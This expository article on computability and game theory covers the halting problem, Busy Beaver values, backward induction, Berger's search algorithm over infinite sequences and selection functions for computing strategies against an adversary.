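# Unlimited Computing Speed and the Search for Strategies against an Adversary

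## What unlimited computing speed could mean

Computability theory, a branch of mathematics, studies which problems a program can solve with unlimited running time and memory. Game theory studies how players should choose when the result depends on one another's choices. Both fields bear on the idea that a player with enough computing speed could find the best way to play by trying every way there is. This sometimes works, depending on the game and on the opponent, who may have just as much speed. But it depends first on what "unlimited speed" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different things.

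A thought experiment from 2020 helps to separate them. On 11 November, according to GreaterWrong's *Hypotheticals* index, a user called Yitz asked on the forum LessWrong what one could do with unlimited computational power. In the story, someone finds a laptop with two input fields and one output field. The first input takes any program that an ordinary computer could run. The second takes a whole number of any size, which sets how many computations the laptop performs per second. After one minute, the output field shows whatever the program has produced, if anything.

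Readers suggested breaking codes, searching for proofs of famous conjectures and finding the strongest possible Go program. Yitz had meant to continue the story but gave up, having thought of few interesting tasks that existing computers could not already do. That view greatly understates what unlimited speed would change in practice, though it is exactly right about what is computable in principle.

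### Any finite speed, infinitely many steps, or an oracle

The laptop's speed has no upper limit, but every speed that the user can type is finite. If the user types the number *s*, the laptop performs 60 × *s* steps and shows the result. A machine that performs one step per second can run the same steps and reach the same output in 60 × *s* seconds. It needs only a finite amount of new memory, because each step uses at most one new memory cell. So a slow machine with enough time and memory can compute anything that the laptop can.

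Some finite computations may be too large for our universe. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI theory, estimates that clever engineering might get about 10^100 computations out of our universe. Getting 10^(10^100) would require outrunning the decay of protons. Arbital treats a computation of that size as equivalent to an infinite one in practice. But infinite cases bring additional mathematical pitfalls, so it can be progress to show that a problem needs only a vast finite computer.

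A different machine speeds up as it runs. Its first step takes half a second, its second a quarter, and its third an eighth. After *n* steps it has used 1 − 1/2^*n* seconds, so all its infinitely many steps fall within the first second. The mathematician Hermann Weyl discussed the idea in 1927, and such devices are now called Zeno machines, after the Greek philosopher known for his paradoxes. Yitz's laptop can't imitate one at any setting, because it completes only finitely many steps in its minute, however large the number in the lower field. A Zeno machine could go through all the whole numbers and finish.

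An oracle is an imagined device that answers any question in a chosen class in one step. Arbital's *Hypercomputer* describes a series of increasingly powerful oracles. A level-1 halting oracle determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A level-2 oracle does the same for programs that can themselves consult a level-1 oracle. The article calls it exceptionally unlikely that anyone will find such a device in the physical world, but uses the idea to reason about what would follow if one existed.

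### Programs, policies and lists

A program is a finite text of instructions for an idealised computer whose memory never runs out. The standard model of that computer is the Turing machine, a device that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. Because every program is a finite text, all programs can be put in a single numbered list, from shortest to longest with ties in alphabetical order, and much of what follows relies on this.

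A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives a player's next move for every history the player may face. In one game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever removes the last stone wins. "Always take one" is a policy for this game, and so is "leave a multiple of three whenever possible, and otherwise take one". A winning strategy wins against every possible play by the opponent. If the pile starts with four stones, the second policy is a winning strategy for the player who moves first.

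A best response, by contrast, is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against one given opponent strategy. With three stones left, the player to move has no winning strategy, because a competent opponent can always take whatever remains. But if the opponent always takes one stone, the player has a best response that wins, which is to take one stone, let the opponent take one, and then take the last.

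The definition of a policy does not require it to be a program. A policy is computable if some program produces its moves and always finishes, however long it takes. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a given number is prime, is decidable if one program finishes with the right answer for every input.

A weaker notion is that of a computably enumerable set, which is a set whose members a program can list. The program may list them in any order and may run forever, but it must eventually list every member and must never list anything else. The programs that eventually stop form such a set. To list them, a computer can run the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, writing down each program when it stops. Programs that never stop will not appear on the list, but a program's absence at any given moment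 does not show that it never stops, since it might stop after a trillion steps and be listed then.

A set is decidable if one program can list its members and another can list everything outside it. To find out whether an item belongs to the set, a user can run both programs side by side until one of them lists the item. With only one of the programs, the user might wait forever.

### The halting problem

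The halting problem asks whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. No program answers it correctly in every case. The proof is short, and its form matters more here than its conclusion. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the version that most textbooks now use:

1. Suppose that there is a program H which takes any program *p* and any input *x*, always finishes, and outputs "yes" if *p* stops on *x* and "no" if *p* runs forever.
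2. A program is a text, so it can serve as input, even to itself. H must therefore give an answer for the pair (*p*, *p*): does *p* stop when its input is its own text?
3. Build a new program *q*. On input *p*, it runs H on the pair (*p*, *p*). If H outputs "yes", *q* goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "no", *q* stops at once.
4. Now run *q* on its own text. If H outputs "yes" for the pair (*q*, *q*), then *q* loops forever and H was wrong. If H outputs "no", then *q* stops and H was wrong again.
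5. So H fails on at least one pair, contrary to the supposition, and no such program exists.

A table can illustrate the argument, with a row for each program, a column for each input, and "stops" or "runs forever" in each cell. The diagonal cells show what each program does when given its own text as input, and the program *q* does the opposite. It therefore differs from the first program on the first input, from the second on the second input, and so on down the list. But *q* is also a program, so it must have a row in the table, and it would have to differ from itself, which is impossible. This method of building an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place is called diagonalisation.

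The proof doesn't depend on computing speed. It uses a predictor, H, and a program, *q*, that can run H on itself and then do the opposite of what H predicts. H may take a second or 10^(10^100) years to answer, because *q* waits for it. Faster hardware would only make H give its wrong answer sooner. If a hostile player replaces *q*, the argument becomes one about games.

Undecidability applies to the whole family of cases, not to any single one. For any single program and input, the answer is "yes" or "no", so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gets that case right. Many cases are also easy. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a program caught in a repeating loop can be detected, because a machine that returns to exactly the same configuration must repeat the same steps. The difficulty comes from programs that run forever without ever repeating a configuration.

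Hamkins and Nenu show that Alan Turing's 1936 paper does not contain the theorem, although most books credit it to that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and asked which of them print infinitely many digits. His argument was also diagonal. If a program could recognise the machines that print infinitely many digits, another program could list them all, flip the first digit of the first machine's output, the second digit of the second's, and so on, and so print a sequence that no machine on the list prints. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis's 1958 book supplied the name. Hamkins and Nenu still find it fair to give Turing qualified credit.

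### Which number to type

The laptop's user enters a program and a speed, waits a minute and sees a blank screen. Either the program never stops or the speed was too low. The user can keep trying higher speeds. Someone who guesses "it never stops" until the screen proves otherwise will change that guess at most once and end up right, but can't be sure the guess is final while the screen stays blank. The user needs a speed high enough that a blank screen proves the program never stops.

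Such numbers exist. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined S(*n*), now called a Busy Beaver value, as the largest number of steps that any two-symbol Turing machine with *n* internal states takes before stopping, counting only machines that stop when started on a blank tape. Any two-symbol, *n*-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after S(*n*) steps will run forever. A program that could compute S(*n*), or an upper bound on it, for every *n* could therefore be used to decide whether any such machine halts. That problem is undecidable, like the general halting problem, so no such program exists.

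For small machines, people can sometimes find the value by hard work. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. A computer running at 786,282 steps per second, an ordinary speed, passes that number in a minute. But nobody could rely on the figure until the collaboration had proved that every five-state machine still running after that many steps will never stop. The proof went through 181,385,789 machines. General methods failed on thirteen of them, which needed individual proofs, and one of these runs for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into its endless loop. The collaboration learned what speed was sufficient only by settling all the machines, so knowing that speed could not have helped with the proof.

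The value for six states is unknown. The record holder on bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, a page that tracks the search, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps, where 10↑↑*k* is a tower of *k* tens, each the exponent of the one below. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation. On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge's list of unsettled six-state machines still had 1,303 entries.

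A proof can establish that a machine never stops, which running the machine cannot do at any speed. Mathematicians have encoded the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in a machine with 744 states that stops only if the hypothesis is false. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The machine therefore never stops, and the laptop would have shown a blank screen however fast it ran the machine. But the laptop could have found a proof by generating every possible text and checking each one in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Alpöge's proof is a Lean text of 17 million lines, so this search would reach it after finitely many steps.

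That method works only for statements that have a proof. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the usual foundation of mathematics. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that these axioms, if they are consistent, cannot prove that the search goes on forever. They therefore cannot prove the value of S(748), and a laptop searching for such a proof would never find one.

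### Deciding, playing and replying

A player who owns the laptop might want it to determine from a game's rules whether either side has a winning strategy and, if so, which side. This question has a definite answer, but it may not be decidable.

Playing the winning strategy is another matter. Imagine a quiz in which the host hands over a program and the contestant wins by stating correctly whether it ever stops. One of the two answers is right every time, so the contestant has a winning strategy, and deciding who can win takes no work at all. Yet no program plays that strategy, since it would solve the halting problem. (One could fairly object that nobody could referee this quiz. A more convincing example needs rules that a program can check.)

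Finding the best reply to a given opponent differs from both. The player now knows the opponent's strategy and wants the best possible result against it. In the example with three stones, a position that loses against good play wins against someone who always takes one. Knowing the opponent's strategy may not be a pure advantage, because that strategy may itself be a program, of any length and running time, built like *q* to work out what the player will do and then do the opposite.

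## Searching every strategy in a finite game

### Working back from the end

The stone-taking game, in which players take one or two stones per turn, is small enough to solve by hand. A player who faces one or two stones can take them all and win. A player who faces three must leave one or two, so the opponent wins. A player who faces four or five can win by leaving three. A player who faces six has no winning move, because the opponent will face four or five.

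Game theorists call this method backward induction. A program first labels every finished game with its result and then works back one move at a time, giving each position the best label its own player can reach from there, or the worst if the opponent is to move. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gives a small example in which White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and each of the nine resulting positions has a number for how good it is for White. If Black makes the best replies, White's three moves lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first.

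If every turn offers finitely many moves and the game has a maximum length, the program reaches the starting position after finitely many steps. The label there is the result that its player can guarantee against every possible opponent, including one who has run the same search on an equally fast computer. Shannon imagined that two chess players of unlimited intellect would look at the board for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

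The method works only if both players can see every earlier move. *Unbeatable Strategies* (Khomskii, 2013) excludes games with chance events, simultaneous moves or hidden moves, then proves that one of the players can always force a win in a finite game without draws. Chance is a minor obstacle, since a program can average over the rolls of a die. Simultaneous and hidden moves are more serious, because a player can't choose the best move for a position without knowing which position it is.

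Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess and found no backward induction in it, although textbooks often credit the paper with the method. Zermelo wanted to know how long a player in a winning position needs to force the win. He argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a player who comes back to an earlier position could have played there the first time as he does the second. Dénes König objected in 1927 that this assumes the opponent would also have played the first time as he does the second.

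László Kalmár closed the gap soon afterwards. He described a player's winning positions as the smallest set that obeys two rules. A position belongs to the set if the player can move from it into the set, or if it is the opponent's turn and every move leads into the set. Schwalbe and Walker don't count this as backward induction either, and they think the first such proof appeared in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Still, a computer can apply Kalmár's rules to any game with finitely many positions, even one that could go on forever. It starts with the positions that are already won and adds others until the rules add no more.

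### Policies, plays and positions

Shannon's method for playing perfect chess is to consider every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, and then work back. Every game ends, because it is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon assumed about thirty legal moves per turn and forty moves per side, which gives roughly 10^120 lines of play. Yitz's laptop could search them and choose its first move in a minute, but Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years. His figures actually give about 10^106 years.

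Many lines of play lead to the same position, so there are far fewer positions than lines. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^43 positions and considered a "dictionary" that lists the right move for each, but he dismissed it as equally impractical.

Trying every policy takes much more computation than either. Suppose a game lasts *T* rounds, and in each round our player moves first and the opponent replies, each choosing between two moves. Our player's policy only needs to depend on the opponent's past moves, since those and the policy determine the player's own past moves. Before round *t*, the opponent has made *t* − 1 moves, which could form any of 2^(*t* − 1) sequences. The policy must therefore specify a move for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*T* − 1) = 2^*T* − 1 situations over the whole game. With two choices in each, there are 2^(2^*T* − 1) policies. There are only 4^*T* complete plays,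 since each round can go in four ways.

For three rounds this gives 128 policies and 64 plays. For ten rounds there are 1,048,576 plays and 2^1023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. The whole ten-round tree has 2,097,151 positions, so an ordinary computer can work back through it in moments, but it could never get through all the policies. Backward induction settles each position once, because the best move there doesn't depend on what the player would have done on another branch. A search through policies instead tries every combination of choices across all the branches. In chess, if White has about thirty moves in each of 10^43 positions, the number of White's policies has more than 10^43 digits.

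None of this matters to the laptop's user, since all these numbers are finite and the laptop can finish any of the searches. But the chess search produces a dictionary with 10^43 entries, which is no use to anyone who wants to play without the laptop.

### Letting every program compete

One suggestion for Yitz's laptop would produce a more portable Go program. The user picks a size limit, say 100 megabytes, generates every program below it, has them all play Go against one another, and keeps the winner. The number of programs has about 240 million digits, but the laptop could still run the tournament because its computing speed is unlimited.

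However, there may be no overall winner. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock beats one that always plays scissors, which beats one that always plays paper, which beats the first. Three Go programs can form the same kind of cycle if each exploits a weakness in the next.

Adding up points always produces a winner, but each program's total depends on which others have entered. Suppose one program plays rock, one plays paper, and ten slightly different programs all play scissors. Rock comes first with ten wins and one loss. A player who chooses each move with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent and would finish well below rock. A list of all programs under 100 megabytes contains a huge number of near-copies and terrible players, and the champion would be whichever program was best at beating those. A perfect Go program might well finish below one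 that specialises in exploiting beginners' mistakes.

The other problem is that some entrants never stop. A program still working on its opening move may be slow or stuck in an endless loop, and the organiser has no general method for determining which, because the halting problem is undecidable. The organiser could set a time limit, but would need to know how long it must be to avoid disqualifying any program that would eventually move.

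### How long to wait

The shortest safe time limit is a busy beaver value, this time for programs of a given length. For any programming language, Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* defines a busy beaver function whose value at *n* is the longest run of any halting program of at most *n* bits. A contestant that must move from a given position is also such a program once the position is written into its text.

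As with the laptop's speed, no computable rule picks a safe time limit for every size. Aaronson gives an argument for Turing machines that also applies to the tournament. Suppose the organiser uses a program to compute a time limit from the size limit *n*. Somebody can then enter a contestant that contains the organiser's program and the number *n*, computes the time limit, counts up to it, and only then makes a move, so that it stops after the limit has passed. The contestant needs a fixed amount of text for the organiser's program and the counting, plus room to write down *n*. If the size limit is 100 megabytes, *n* is 800 million bits, a number that takes only 30 bits to write. For every large enough *n*, the contestant therefore fits under the size limit and exceeds the time limit. This means that the busy beaver function eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

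Aaronson notes that instead of the limit itself, the organiser would only need to know which program that stops takes the longest. The organiser could start that program alongside all the others and disqualify any still running when it finished. But no program can identify the slowest one for every program size.

For two-symbol Turing machines with one to four states, the longest runs are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. The five-state value of about 47 million, which Blanchard and colleagues proved, was the first new one in over forty years. The six-state record dates from June 2025. Asked to convey the size of the previous record, a tower of ten million tens, Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, said that so many grains of sand would fill about that many copies of the observable universe. (Dividing such a number by the grains in one universe barely changes it.)

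Shawn Ligocki, who searches for these machines, explained in the comments under Aaronson's post why one extra state makes so much difference. The record holders share a design in which each machine computes a fast-growing function, checks a remainder, and either stops or repeats. The five-state champion multiplies on each round, the six-state champion of 2022 takes an exponential, and the current six-state champion builds a tower of exponents.

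The machines that nobody can settle are a greater obstacle than the long runs. Bbchallenge's list of unsettled six-state machines has 1,303 entries, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. Probabilistic arguments suggest that one of them, Antihydra, almost certainly runs forever, but proving this would require solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture, which asks where a simple arithmetical rule leads when applied repeatedly. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an AI system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that found and proved rules for eleven unsettled machines. Each rule covers many steps at once, which makes simulation much faster, but it is still unknown whether any of the eleven ever stops.

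Proof also fails beyond some number of states. The 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, and much smaller machines can now do the same. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record stood at 432 states until 11 October 2026 and had fallen to 215 ten days later, with AI models helping to check the constructions. So, if those axioms are sound, they can't be used to prove the busy beaver value for 215 or more states. In 2020 Aaronson guessed that 20 states would be enough to make the value unprovable, and after the records of 2025 he wondered whether seven, eight or nine might be enough.

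A tournament with any fixed clock will still finish, but the clock will exclude some programs that would have moved later and might have played brilliantly. This is a small loss for Go or chess, because backward induction is a program that plays perfectly, and anyone can work out in advance a number of steps within which it must finish.

### What speed leaves to the user

Shannon chose chess partly because its permitted moves and its goal are "sharply defined". To find the best policy for running a fusion reactor, someone would first have to write a program that predicts the results of each action, and then define which results count as success. The laptop would search the game as the program describes it, including any mistakes in that description.

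A small change to the rules can make it possible to prove something about a game's outcome without a search. Shannon considered a version of chess in which a player may pass. White can then always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position with no winning move. This proof does not apply to ordinary chess, where passing is not allowed.

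The user may also want a policy that works without the laptop. In some games, a perfect policy is very short. In the stone-taking game, it is "leave a multiple of three". For Nim, where players take any number of matches from one of several piles, Shannon describes a test that uses the binary digits of the pile sizes, and engineers had already built a machine that played the game perfectly. Shannon doubted that anyone would find such a formula for chess, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated. Checkers lies somewhere in between. Khomskii notes that Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved it by computer in 2007.

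A user can find out how small and fast a perfect policy can be with the laptop, without running a tournament. The user sets a size limit and a maximum number of steps per move. Backward induction gives the best result that a player can guarantee. The laptop then plays every program within those limits against every possible sequence of opposing moves, and keeps the ones that always do at least that well. The step limit ensures that every test ends. If no program passes, no perfect policy exists within those limits, and typing a larger number into the lower field won't produce one.

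## Searching infinitely many strategies in finite time

Suppose two players take turns writing 0 or 1, with no last round. A policy must give a bit for each of infinitely many histories, and backward induction has no final position to start from. Listing the policies doesn't help either, because diagonalisation produces a policy missing from any numbered list. Even a Zeno machine, which can finish one infinite list, would miss almost all of the policies.

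For many such games, however, an ordinary program can determine in finite time whether a winning policy exists, and produce one if it does. The method grew out of an algorithm in Ulrich Berger's 1990 doctoral thesis. The computer scientist Martín Escardó explained that algorithm to programmers in *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007).

### Berger's algorithm

The algorithm searches the set of all infinite sequences of bits. Its input is a test, a program that can look up any bit of a sequence and always returns yes or no. Its output is a sequence, the candidate, that passes the test if any sequence does. Running the test once on the candidate therefore shows whether any sequence passes.

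The algorithm builds the candidate from left to right. It writes 0 if some passing sequence starts with 0, and otherwise writes 1. It then fixes that bit and chooses the next one the same way.

Finding out whether some passing sequence starts with 0 looks as hard as the original problem. The algorithm does it by calling itself to build a candidate among the sequences that start with 0, then running the test on that candidate. This call leads to another for sequences that start with 00, and so on. The calls eventually stop because the program works out a bit only when the test looks it up, and the test needs only finitely many bits.

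Take the test "the third bit is 1 and the fourth is 0":

1. To choose the first bit, the program needs to know whether a passing sequence starts with 0. It runs the test on the candidate that starts with 0, and the test looks up the third bit. The program has to choose the second bit before it can supply the third, so it checks whether a passing sequence starts with 00.
2. This again requires a third bit, so the program checks whether a passing sequence starts with 000. The test sees that the third bit is 0 and answers no. The candidate that starts with 00 must therefore continue with 1.
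3. The test now looks up the fourth bit. The program tries 0010, and the test answers yes without looking any further.
4. So a passing sequence starts with 00, and therefore one starts with 0. The program writes 0 as the first bit, and the same checks give 0, 1 and 0 for the next three.
5. After 0010 the test answers yes whatever follows, so every later bit is 0.

The candidate is 0010000…, and it passes. If the test had been "the third bit is both 1 and 0", the program would have found no passing sequence that starts with 0 at any stage, so it would have written 1 every time. The resulting candidate, 1111…, would have failed, proving that no sequence passes.

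### Why the search stops

A test that always halts reads only finitely many bits of any one sequence. It might read ten bits of one sequence and a million of another, so it is not obvious that some fixed number of bits is enough for every sequence.

Suppose that no such number existed. Then there would be infinitely many finite starts after which the test still needed more bits. Infinitely many of them would begin with 0, or infinitely many with 1. Choose a first bit that infinitely many of them share, then choose a second bit in the same way, and continue. This produces an infinite sequence on which the test never has enough bits and so never answers, which contradicts the assumption that it answers on every sequence. This argument is known as König's lemma, after the Dénes König who objected to Zermelo's proof about chess. In topology, the corresponding property of the set of sequences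 is called compactness, and a compact set behaves like a finite one in many ways.

If the test never reads past the *n*th bit, the calls can go at most *n* deep, because each call fixes one more bit. In the example, *n* is 4. The algorithm doesn't need *n* as an input, and it only runs the test without examining its source code.

The test must answer on every sequence, including those that no program can produce. Escardó (2007) points out in *Infinite sets that admit fast exhaustive search* that the result fails if the test is only required to answer on computable sequences. The sequence constructed in König's argument may not be computable, so a test could answer on every computable sequence and still have no single bound. In a game, play must therefore always end, even when the players are not programs.

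Berger's algorithm is slow because its running time grows exponentially with the position of the last bit the test reads. On Escardó's laptop, it took about a minute to find that bits 10 and 20 of a sequence can differ. A later version works out only the bits the test reads. It gave the same answer for bits 2^300 and 2^400 in less than a hundredth of a second.

Escardó (2008), in *Exhaustible sets in higher-type computation*, calls a set searchable if some program can do for it what Berger's algorithm does for bit sequences. Every finite, non-empty set of whole numbers is searchable, but no infinite one is. We can always check whether a given program has stopped by step *n*, so a program that could search all values of *n* would solve the halting problem. Therefore, if a player may name any whole number and wins if a given program has stopped by that step, no search can determine in every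 case whether there is a winning move.

Writing *n* as a sequence of *n* zeros followed by ones does not get round this, because the infinite sequence of zeros stands for no whole number, and a test that counts the zeros would never finish on it. Escardó shows that adding this sequence to the whole numbers, as a "point at infinity", makes them searchable. The test must then give an answer for this sequence too, which would mean determining whether the program above ever stops.

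### From sequences to policies

If every history offers finitely many moves, a program can list all the histories, starting with the shortest. A policy is then an infinite sequence of choices, one for each history on the list. If there are always two moves, the policy is a sequence of bits. Escardó proved that the set of such sequences is also searchable when the number of options varies, as long as a program can list the options at each position.

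Now suppose that every play reaches a result after finitely many moves. A program can then find out whether policy A beats policy B by playing them against each other. To find out whether A beats every opposing policy, it searches for a B that A fails to beat. This search always finishes, so a second, outer search can use it as a test to look for an A that beats every B. Whether such an A exists is therefore decidable, and if one does, the outer search produces a winning policy that a program can play. The inner search covers every opponent, however fast, including those whose policies no program could compute.

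If every history offers finitely many moves and every play ends, then by König's argument all plays end within some fixed number of rounds. The tree of possible plays is therefore finite, and a program could explore it from the first move without knowing how deep it goes. This again takes far less computation than searching whole policies.

The requirement that every play reaches a result is essential. Suppose that the first player wins if the second never plays 1. The second player can avoid defeat by playing 1, but if the second player keeps playing 0, a referee program can never return a winner. A search for an opposing policy that avoids defeat would try one 0 after another and never finish.

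### Selection functions

In *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction*, Escardó and Oliva (2009) found that backward induction and Berger's algorithm use the same operation. Suppose a player must choose a move from a set *X*, and a function *p* gives the outcome *p*(*x*) of each move *x*. A selection function *ε* takes the whole function *p* and returns a move *ε*(*p*). For a player who wants the highest payoff, *ε* returns a move that maximizes *p*, and for an opponent who wants to keep that payoff low, it returns one that minimizes *p*. In Berger's algorithm, *X* contains only 0 and 1, and *ε* returns 0 if *p*(0) is "yes" and 1 otherwise.

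The product of two selection functions applies to a game with two moves. The first player chooses *x* using *ε*, the second chooses *y* using *δ*, and the outcome is *q*(*x*, *y*).

- For each *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the move that *δ* selects when the outcome of each *y* is *q*(*x*, *y*). This is the second player's policy.
- Let *a* be the move that *ε* selects when the outcome of each *x* is *q*(*x*, *b*(*x*)). This is the first player's move, given how the second will reply.
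- The product, written *ε* ⊗ *δ*, returns the play (*a*, *b*(*a*)).

This is backward induction for two rounds, and repeating the product extends it to any fixed number of rounds.

Escardó and Oliva, in *Computing Nash Equilibria of Unbounded Games* (2012), removed the fixed number of rounds. Their program first checks whether the game is over. If it is, no moves remain. If not, the program takes the product of the current player's selection function with the result of applying the same procedure to the rest of the game. It starts at the first round and works out later rounds as it needs them, so it doesn't need to know in advance where the game ends. The program must finish, because otherwise it would trace out an infinite series of moves during which the game was never over, and the rules exclude that.

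They proved that the resulting policies form a subgame perfect equilibrium. This means that from every position, including those the players never reach, no player could do better by changing only their own moves.

The theorem also covers games with infinitely many possible moves. For example, the first player might name a whole number *n*, after which *n* more rounds follow. Every play ends, but there is no maximum length. However, the theorem takes the players' selection functions as given, and a selection function can exist without being computable. In a game of winning and losing, there is always a rule that picks a winning number when one exists, but a program for that rule would have to search the whole numbers. If all the sets of moves are searchable, compactness again limits the length of the game. So in games with no limit on their length, search alone can't supply all the selection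 functions.

The options in most real games also depend on earlier moves. *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (Escardó and Oliva, 2022) extends the product to such games, with noughts and crosses as the main example. The definitions and proofs are written in Agda, a programming language that also checks proofs, so the code that computes a strategy comes with a checked proof that the strategy is optimal.

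### Cutting a cake exactly

The 2012 paper works through a puzzle in which a player has infinitely many possible moves. Jeremy and Marie have two identical cakes. Jeremy cuts the first into two pieces, and Marie decides whether to choose first or let him choose first. He then cuts the second cake, and whoever chose second last time chooses first. Whoever chooses first always takes the larger piece.

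Let *f* be the size of the smaller piece of the first cake. If Marie chooses first, she gets 1 − *f*, and Jeremy will cut almost nothing off the second cake and keep the rest. If she lets him choose first, she gets *f*, and he will cut the second cake in half, which gives her *f* + 1/2 in total. She should therefore choose first if *f* is below 1/4 and second if it is above. Jeremy does best by cutting at exactly 1/4, so he gets 5/4 cakes and Marie gets 3/4.

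The calculation is simple, but no program can follow Marie's rule exactly for every cut, because a program can only read a real number through closer and closer approximations. Suppose it learns that *f* is within 1/100 of 1/4, then within 1/1000, and so on. At some point it must stop reading and choose, and whichever choice it makes will be wrong for some cut that fits everything it has read.

If *f* is within 1/1000 of 1/4, Marie loses at most 1/500 of a cake by making the wrong choice. A program can therefore always find an epsilon-optimal choice, one whose payoff is within a chosen small amount, epsilon, of the best achievable. The thesis *Exact Real Search* (2024) applies searchable sets to optimisation and regression, where the quantities are also real numbers.

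### Repeated games with discounted payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other does. Discounting is a common way to keep the total payoff finite when the game repeats forever. It multiplies each round's payoff by a smaller weight than the previous round's.

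*Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) applies selection functions to this game with weights of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. The total depends on the whole infinite play, but the first few rounds determine it approximately. With these weights, the payoffs from successive rounds are the digits of the total in base 4, so the program doesn't need to add them.

The search still has to compare totals. Comparing them digit by digit gives an answer if they differ but runs forever if they are equal. Hedges found that the search does get stuck this way, so he compared only the first four digits and allowed a margin of 1/64.

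For each round, the program computes the totals that would follow each of the four pairs of moves. It keeps the pairs from which neither player could gain more than about the margin by changing only their own move. The infinite product then combines the rounds. More than one pair may remain in a round, so the result is a set of plays. The program crashed before printing anything when Hedges stored this set as a list, but once he stored it as a searchable set, the program could return a play that passed any given test.

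After about five minutes, his laptop printed a play with three rounds of mutual defection followed by mutual cooperation. The switch in round four has no strategic meaning. A player who cooperates in that round loses only 1/256, which is less than the margin, so the program accepts any moves from there on and picks cooperation because it comes first in its list. With three digits instead of four, the program determines only two rounds. Hedges thought that five digits might be feasible on a fast processor, but that the running time might grow as a tower of exponents whose height is the number of digits.

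Hedges's weights rule out equilibria in which the players cooperate, which explains why the method found only defection. This result puzzled him, and he left it as an open problem, because infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas can have equilibria in which both players cooperate because each would punish a betrayal. With his weights, cooperating in the first round lowers a player's total payoff by 1/4. A player who always defects gets at least 1 point per round, and nobody can get more than 3, so the reward for cooperating is at most 2 extra points in every later round. After discounting, those points add up to 2 × (1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1/6, which is less than 1/4. The same comparison holds in every later round, so mutual defection throughout is the only equilibrium play, and the program's results were correct for the rounds it settled.

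The experiment therefore can't show whether the method would miss cooperation among more patient players. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation only if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. With discounting that mild, the payoffs no longer work as base-4 digits, so the program would need a representation of real numbers that supports addition. There is still some reason to expect the method to miss equilibria, because *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) showed that no selection function that returns a set of moves can compute all the subgame perfect plays of a game.

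## How each reply by an adversary makes the question harder

A program can nest any number of searches over bit sequences and still finish, because the set of bit sequences is compact. The set of whole numbers is not compact, and if players may name any whole number, even a one-move game can be undecidable. More moves can make it harder still to determine who wins, and logicians can measure exactly how much harder.

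### One move, two moves, three moves

*Undecidable Problems* (Poonen, 2012) describes games in which players A and B take turns naming whole numbers. A starts, both players see every number, and the game stops after *m* moves. A program that always finishes then works out the winner from the *m* numbers. Kalmár proved that exactly one player has a winning strategy.

Poonen proves that no program can always determine which player can win, and his proof needs only a one-move game. Player A names a number and wins if a given program *p* stops within that many steps. A can win exactly when *p* eventually stops, so a program that could determine the winner for every *p* would solve the halting problem.

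Longer games can pose harder questions about *p*, which now takes a whole number as its input:

- **Two moves.** A names a bound. B replies with an input above that bound and a number of steps, and wins if *p* stops on that input within those steps. (A single number can encode B's pair.) A can win exactly when *p* stops on only finitely many inputs.
- **Three moves.** A names a bound, B names an input above it, and A names a number of steps. A wins if *p* stops on B's input within those steps. A can win exactly when *p* stops on all but finitely many inputs.

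A level-1 halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program stops, settles the one-move game but not the two-move game. A program can ask the oracle, for each bound, whether *p* ever stops on a larger input. If A can win, the program eventually finds a bound that works. If A cannot win, the program keeps trying bounds forever, and determining that this search never ends requires a level-2 oracle.

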